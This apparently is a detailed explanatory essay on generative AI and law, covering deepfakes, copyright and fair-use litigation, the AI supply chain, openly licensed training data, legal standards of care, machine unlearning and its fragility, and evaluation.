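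The sharpest disagreement was about deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Legal scholars at the workshop expected them to cause new kinds of defamation-related harm. Participants with a computer privacy background asked whether a fake intimate image also violated intimate privacy, since a convincing forgery can hurt its victim much as a real picture would. The defamation lawyers replied that the law would probably not recognise a privacy harm, though the victim could sue for defamation or false light, a claim against someone who publicly presents a person in a misleading and highly offensive way.

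This disagreement is partly about labels, because US law traditionally classes false light as a privacy tort. The lawyers may have been thinking of a different privacy claim, for publicising private facts, which requires the facts to be true. But the category also matters in practice. If a forger writes "AI-generated" across a fake sexual picture, viewers aren't misled, so claims for defamation or false light become difficult. The person in the picture may still be nearly as humiliated. The computer scientists had therefore noticed a harm that the law of false speech doesn't always cover. However, a broad privacy claim that didn't depend on falsity might also cover satire and caricature.

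Legislators have since banned many of these images without choosing between the two views. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers both real and forged intimate images. For a real picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For a forgery, they must show instead that the person did not consent to its publication. In both cases the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, so the Act mixes the concerns of privacy and defamation law. In England and Wales, a 2025 act made it a sexual offence to create a forged intimate image of an adult without consent. This applies even if nobody else sees the image, whereas defamation requires publication to a third party.

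### Intellectual property beyond training

Copyright infringement normally requires volition, meaning that a person intentionally made a copy, but the person need not know that the copy was illegal. Someone who photocopies a poem, mistakenly believing that its copyright has expired, still infringes.

Some workshop participants feared that AI companies would describe their own design choices as "internal" to the system. A company chooses its training data and decides whether to filter outputs, yet it might claim that the machine copied a passage by itself. Courts tend to treat purely internal copies as fair use, so this claim could protect the company from liability. Cooper and colleagues answered that the technology rarely dictates such choices. Users can also deliberately prompt a model for protected text, which makes responsibility harder to assign. In the training cases, however, whether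 a company chose to copy has mattered less than participants feared. Lemley and Cooper note that defendants concede that the training data contains copies and argue that the copying was fair use.

Generative AI also raises the question of who owns its outputs. In 2023, US copyright did not cover works made purely by a computer, and Cooper and colleagues predicted strong economic pressure on courts to give users copyright in valuable outputs. So far, courts have not done this. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. Because Thaler named the machine as sole author, the ruling leaves open how much a person must contribute to own a work made with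 AI. US patent law similarly requires a human inventor, which matters for drugs that researchers design with these models.

Copyright covers expression but not ideas, and a prompt can contain either or both. A prompt like "a sonnet about winter" is only an idea, so the machine supplies the expression and nobody owns it. When a user pastes in three pages of their own story and asks for lighter punctuation, the prompt is already protected expression, and most of it remains in the output. Many prompts fall somewhere in between, and Cooper and colleagues thought that the person's contribution and the system's might sometimes be impossible to separate.

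Trade secrets are at risk when a company fine-tunes a model on confidential documents, because the model may memorize the documents and an outsider may extract them. AI companies depend on scraping, the automated collection of other people's web pages, for training data, yet they use technical and legal measures to stop others from training on their models' outputs.

### Is training fair use?

In June 2025, two federal judges in California held that copying books to train language models was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge treated the company's acquisition of pirated books as a separate matter, and Anthropic later settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors lost largely because they had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge added that such copying would often be illegal if authors could prove that machine-written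 books were crowding out their own, an argument called market dilution.

Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports that the AI developer ROSS Intelligence then lost the first US appellate ruling on the subject. ROSS had built a search tool for lawyers. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and passages from court opinions that answered it well or badly. They based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' rival service.

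Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, she held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, to compete directly. The court upheld a judgment covering 2,243 headnotes.

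Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it. Westlaw's guidelines give this objection some support, since editors were generally supposed to follow the language of the opinion they were summarizing. But the editors also had to select the important points and add enough context for each headnote to stand alone, which helps explain why the Third Circuit saw some creativity in the headnotes.

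ROSS's non-generative tool returned only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never displayed a headnote. The company still lost, so an AI developer in the Third Circuit can't assume that training is fair merely because the outputs copy no protected text. The ruling is much less of a guide to a general chatbot trained on millions of novels, because such a chatbot isn't built to replace one particular book.

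The next major decision is due in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is considering suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by newspapers, authors and other publishers. Both sides have asked him to rule without a trial. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, the companies argue that their models learn from works and don't reproduce them, while the publishers argue that the companies are copying works without permission for competing products. On 6 November 2026 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

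Matthew Sag, a law professor, formally supports neither side in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. He argues that training is highly transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose, because it extracts statistical patterns and the outputs usually look nothing like any one source. He accepts that memorizing even 0.001% of trillions of tokens adds up to a lot of text, but thinks that what matters is whether models ordinarily reproduce protected expression. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, denies that training has a transformative purpose and adds that such a purpose wouldn't be enough to make it fair use. It relies on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, which gave more weight to whether a new use serves the same purpose as the original.

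The Copyright Alliance and Sag also disagree about licence fees. The Alliance points to existing markets in licences for AI training. Sag replies that deals with large publishers show that access to valuable collections is worth paying for, but that finding and paying hundreds of millions of web authors would be impossible. Both may be right about the facts. A lost licence fee counts as harm only if the owner was entitled to charge for that use, so the argument from lost fees depends heavily on whether training is transformative.

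Even groups that speak for authors disagree about market dilution. The Authors Guild is among the plaintiffs, while the Authors Alliance filed a brief against the dilution theory. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, warns on the Alliance's behalf that a rule made for AI would spread beyond AI. McSherry and Noble (2026), in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, add that researchers, journalists and people with disabilities also depend on fair use and aren't represented in the case. McSherry co-wrote the GenLaw report. The theory's supporters can answer that the statute requires courts to consider a use's effect on the market for the original, and that no human competitor writes as fast as a machine.

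Sag concedes two points that could go against OpenAI. Using information from a particular source to build a direct substitute for it could weaken the incentive to produce the original, which is close to what the newspapers fear. Downloading books from pirate sites could also count against fair use if OpenAI bypassed a realistic way of buying them. Sag considers it a question of fact whether buying and scanning millions of printed books was realistic. Stein's decision will be the first on AI training and fair use from a court in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the first anywhere on the claims of news publishers.

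## The supply chain and the four research questions

Who is responsible for a copied passage or a leaked phone number depends partly on who did what to build the system. Cooper and colleagues describe this work as the generative-AI supply chain, an idea they took from *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. It has eight stages:

1. People create works, such as novels and photographs.
2. Someone turns the works into data, for example by scanning a book.
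3. Someone collects the data into a training dataset and decides what to leave out.
4. A developer pre-trains a base model on the dataset.
5. The same developer or another one fine-tunes the model.
6. Someone releases the model or deploys it in a system.
7. Users prompt the system to generate outputs.
8. Developers align the model, which means adjusting it further so that its outputs fit their policies.

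The stages don't always come in this order. Developers may align a model before and after deploying it, and outputs can become training data for the next model.

One company may handle most of the supply chain, but often several organizations share it. For example, the nonprofit LAION compiled the dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION published captions and web addresses instead of the pictures, so whoever trained a model had to download the pictures. A photographer who objects to this use would therefore have to consider LAION's liability separately from the trainer's.

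Suppose a third company fine-tunes the model on fashion photographs and a fourth puts it in a shopping app. Customers will complain to the fourth company, which may not know which pictures were in the training data or even whether anyone aligned the model. LAION, at the other end of the supply chain, could not have foreseen the app. Such gaps in knowledge are common even with models anyone can download. Meta, for example, published the weights of its Llama models but not the details of their training data.

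Decisions at one stage also change the risks at another. Training a model on someone's private messages is much less dangerous if the model never leaves that person's phone than if thousands of strangers can prompt it.

### Openly licensed data and centralization

The report's research agenda begins with whether a few large companies or many smaller groups will control generative AI. Developers gather data from millions of creators, but only a few companies can afford to train the largest models. Copyright could increase this concentration if developers need permission for their training data. Developers could instead train only on public-domain works and works whose owners let anyone reuse and modify them.

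In 2023, Cooper and colleagues wrote that such attempts had produced "mixed results". They cited only CommonCanvas, an image generator that Cooper had helped develop using Creative Commons pictures. According to Cooper's thesis, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, people rated CommonCanvas's pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2. That is better than "mixed results" suggests, though it is little evidence of how well the approach works for text.

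The main test for text came two years later, when Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and old books. Cooper was again a co-author. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half the benchmarks. It did well on code and academic knowledge but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because the dataset contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

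These rival models dated from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, did better on most benchmarks after training on 36 trillion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues were already short of text at 2 trillion tokens and had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. The shortage is worse in other languages. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, less than half a percent of Qwen3's total.

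Quantity isn't the only problem. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) used the same training procedure on nine datasets, and models trained on the filtered Common Pile did worse than models trained on the best web data. Another dataset, *MixtureVitae* (2025), came close to FineWeb-Edu, a well-regarded web dataset, on the average of 11 tests, but almost entirely because of its results on two of them. FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine.

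MixtureVitae also has looser legal standards. It includes text that its makers consider low-risk and a large amount of text written by models. Kandpal and colleagues excluded model-written text because it isn't settled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. They also had to watch for "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a license they had no right to grant. For YouTube transcripts, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand.

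Even a genuine open licence may not settle whether a text can be used for training. Share-alike licences, which Wikipedia uses, require anyone who adapts a work to release the result on the same terms. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) excludes share-alike text on the assumption that a model is a derivative work of its training data, while the Common Pile includes such text. The amount of usable open text therefore depends on whether a model is legally a derivative work, which is unsettled.

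If open data can't support the strongest models and courts require permission to use other data, companies that can buy licences or already own large collections will have the advantage. Broad fair-use rulings would let small developers use the web for free too, but they would still have to pay for computing. The open model BLOOM, released in 2022, took 3.5 months to train on 384 specialised chips, and its computing, including development, cost an estimated $2–5 million. Cooper and colleagues expected synthetic data to help rich companies as well, since those companies could produce their own. The report lists antitrust enforcement, subsidies and publicly funded AI infrastructure among possible responses.

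*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) finds that most large-scale pre-training still uses mass-collected data with little regard for licences.

### Rules, standards and reasonable care

Cooper and colleagues also asked what the law should require of people who build and use generative AI. The law can set a rule, which fixes the requirement in advance, or a standard, which leaves more to judgment. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has a rule specifying which kinds of data count as identifying a patient. Trade secret law uses a standard that requires companies to make efforts "reasonable under the circumstances" to protect their secrets. Where no specific law applies, courts often ask whether someone behaved reasonably. Professions also develop their own best practices, which can influence what courts consider reasonable.

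The standard of reasonable care has to change as the technology does. A developer who tested a chatbot against every known extraction method in early 2023 would have missed the trick of telling it to repeat one word forever. After researchers published that trick, failing to test for it looked much more careless. New protections can raise the standard too. In cybersecurity, the US Federal Trade Commission has argued that companies act unfairly if they don't adopt widely used, cost-effective safeguards. Courts may still expect less of a small company than of a large one.

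The report goes too far in claiming that once concrete technical standards exist, meeting them is by definition enough to be reasonable. US courts usually treat compliance with an industry's standards as evidence of reasonable care, which a claimant can still rebut. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although the industry had no general practice of carrying them. This matters for AI because developers will write many of the early standards themselves, and the report predicts that courts will defer somewhat to developers' own judgment until the technology settles.

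A rule can also be precise about timing but unclear about what it requires. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) discusses California's Consumer Privacy Act, which gives businesses 45 days, extendable to 90, to respond to a request to delete personal data. A company can easily meet that deadline for a customer database, but it is much less clear what it would have to do about a model already trained on the data.

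### Why takedown is not unlearning

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act generally protects websites from liability for infringing uploads if the sites promptly remove them after the copyright owner sends a notice. Removal works for an uploaded video because the site knows where it is stored and can delete it without changing any other video. A trained model, however, doesn't store each training example in a separate place.

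The temperature model from the report's glossary shows what makes removal difficult. Suppose it averages 1,000 readings to get 15°C, and someone wants to remove a reading of 25°C. The new average is (15,000 − 25) / 999, or about 14.99°C. This calculation is easy because an average is a sum divided by a count. The first proposal for machine unlearning, in 2015, rewrote learning algorithms as sums to take advantage of this.

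Undoing a language model's training on one passage is harder. Each passage slightly changes a huge number of weights, and the size of each change depends on the current weights, which depend on every earlier passage. A developer would therefore also have to work out how the passage affected all the later changes. Cooper and colleagues concluded in 2023 that neither the "impact" of an example nor its "removal" was well defined.

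Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing data's effect on the model's weights and suppressing unwanted outputs.

The "gold standard" for removal is to delete the data from the training dataset and train a new model from scratch, so the deleted data can't have influenced the new weights. But BLOOM's 3.5 months of training would exceed even California's extended deadline, and a developer would have to start again when the next requests came in. One method that takes less computation is to train separate models on separate parts of the data, so that only one needs retraining. Developers have to plan for this before training, which rules it out for existing models such as Llama 3 405B.

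Other methods adjust the weights of the existing model and try to prove that the result is statistically close to a retrained one. For any set T of possible models, the proof must show that

P(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Here ε works as it does in differential privacy, while δ allows for a small extra difference in probability. Most of these proofs apply to simpler models than the ones behind chatbots.

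Suppression takes fewer resources. A developer can train the model further to avoid certain content, or add a filter that blocks it. Bogen and colleagues doubt that this counts as unlearning, since the training data may still affect the weights. If a law requires removal, suppression probably won't satisfy it, but sometimes the law requires less. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

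Conversely, removing content from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't generate it. If a developer deleted every copyrighted picture of Spiderman and retrained an image generator, the model might still produce a recognisable Spiderman by learning from other pictures, such as photographs of people in Halloween costumes. The developer could delete those too, then pictures of comic books, spiders and everything red and blue, but the model would become much less useful long before anyone could guarantee that it wouldn't generate Spiderman.

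The Spiderman case is hypothetical. The paper's real example is a picture of Mickey Mouse generated by the CommonCanvas model. The model's training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey, but it did include personal photographs showing him, which the photographers had openly licensed. The example shows that checking licences can miss a copyrighted character, but not that a model can produce a character absent from its training data.

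A user can also put removed information back through the prompt. Suppose a developer removes a man's medical records, but the model has learned from similar patients. If someone enters his age, address and other details, the model may still infer his illness. Changing a model also can't control what people do with outputs that look harmless. An explanation of a chemical reaction that helps a student may also give someone the missing step for making a poison.

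Both removal and suppression can affect more than the developer intended. A filter that blocks Spiderman may also block a lawful parody. The filter probably has to be trained on pictures of Spiderman, so the system still contains information that the developer may have removed from the model.

Retraining could also mislead a court. An AI company might train a new model without an artist's work, get a similar picture from it and argue that the artist's work hadn't caused the original output. But other people's copies or adaptations of the work may still be in the training data. A different picture wouldn't prove that the work had caused the original output either, because training involves chance and two models trained on the same data can produce different pictures.

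Bogen and colleagues still see limited uses for unlearning. Retraining a model without their data may be enough for people who object only to its use without consent, whatever the model later outputs. Developers can remove some clearly dangerous items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, and suppression can make harmful outputs less likely. They suggest that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts, rather than expect perfect results. They also thought the technology was unlikely to improve much soon.

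Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, are more hopeful. They agree that retraining guarantees little about outputs, but they think researchers can certify that a model won't reveal someone's data. They would prefer a model with that guarantee, even if it was trained on the data, to one that wasn't trained on the data but might reveal the same facts anyway.

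They argue that comparing weights is the wrong test because a tiny change in a model's weights can have a large effect. If a model calculates a × b × x, with a = 1,000 and x = 1, changing b by 0.001 changes the output by 1. A company could also fabricate a training history as proof that it had removed someone's data.

Alkhatib and colleagues would instead set a statistical limit on bad outputs, using methods such as conformal prediction. Conformal prediction scores a set of test examples and uses the scores to choose a threshold. With 999 examples and an accepted error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. A new example of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of scoring no higher than the threshold. For unlearning, a similar guarantee might limit how often a system reveals private information, and checking it would not require retraining the model.

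This is a more practical goal than exact removal, but it depends on new prompts resembling the test examples, and someone trying to extract private data will choose unusual prompts. Developers would also need a reliable way to score the harm. That is fairly easy for a leaked phone number, but nobody has a formula for whether two pictures are too similar under copyright law. A guarantee about outputs also doesn't help someone who objects to a company training on their data at all.

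### Evaluation and data that comes back

The need for a score leads to the report's last question, how to evaluate generative AI. A court can consider the particular works in a dispute, how someone used them and what harm followed. Machine-learning researchers usually choose a metric and apply it to thousands of examples. A test for 50 matching tokens treats a passage from a novel and a standard legal notice the same way, and it misses a close paraphrase of either. But it lets researchers compare models consistently, which they couldn't do with separate court decisions.

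The result also depends on when someone runs the test, since measured memorization can rise as extraction methods improve. A low score shows only that the methods used found little memorization. A contract that limited how much a model could memorize would need to specify the test.

A model can also change after someone has tested it. In the report's example, a developer removes one person's data, and someone later fine-tunes the model on very similar data. The removed data may then effectively "resurface". The 2023 report called this speculative but not baseless, because other researchers had shown that fine-tuning could undo alignment.

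There is now stronger evidence that unlearning methods are fragile. Bogen and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers restored a model's suppressed knowledge of biological hazards by training it on unrelated, harmless information. Later work, including *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), has also found these methods fragile.

Keeping material out of the training data seems to last longer than unlearning it afterwards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering medical text before training with applying an unlearning method called RMU after training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical text to see how quickly the knowledge returned. In models with 1.8 billion weights, undoing the most effective filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. RMU also lost its effect faster than filtering as models grew.

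*DETER* (2026) went further by suppressing a subject during pre-training as well as filtering it out. The effect lasted more than twice as long under later fine-tuning as with filtering alone or RMU. This is an improvement for developers who know in advance what to exclude, but it doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives after training. The experiments also concerned whole subjects, not one person's records.

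Resurfacing is also a supply-chain problem. The company that removes the data may test its model carefully, publish the weights and never learn that a customer has brought the data back. The customer may not know that anyone removed it. The title of *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) suggests that even a successful test before release may not establish that the data is gone.

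Two of the report's authors, Cooper and Abigail Jacobs, later worked with Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and others on a paper that treats evaluating generative AI as a social-science measurement problem. Political scientists can't measure democracy directly, so they first define it, then choose indicators and check whether these fit the definition. Wallach and colleagues propose that AI evaluations likewise separate the broad concept, its precise definition, the test and the results. In a dispute over memorization, a lawyer who thinks a paraphrase should count is challenging the definition, while an expert who thinks the researchers used the wrong prompts is challenging the test.
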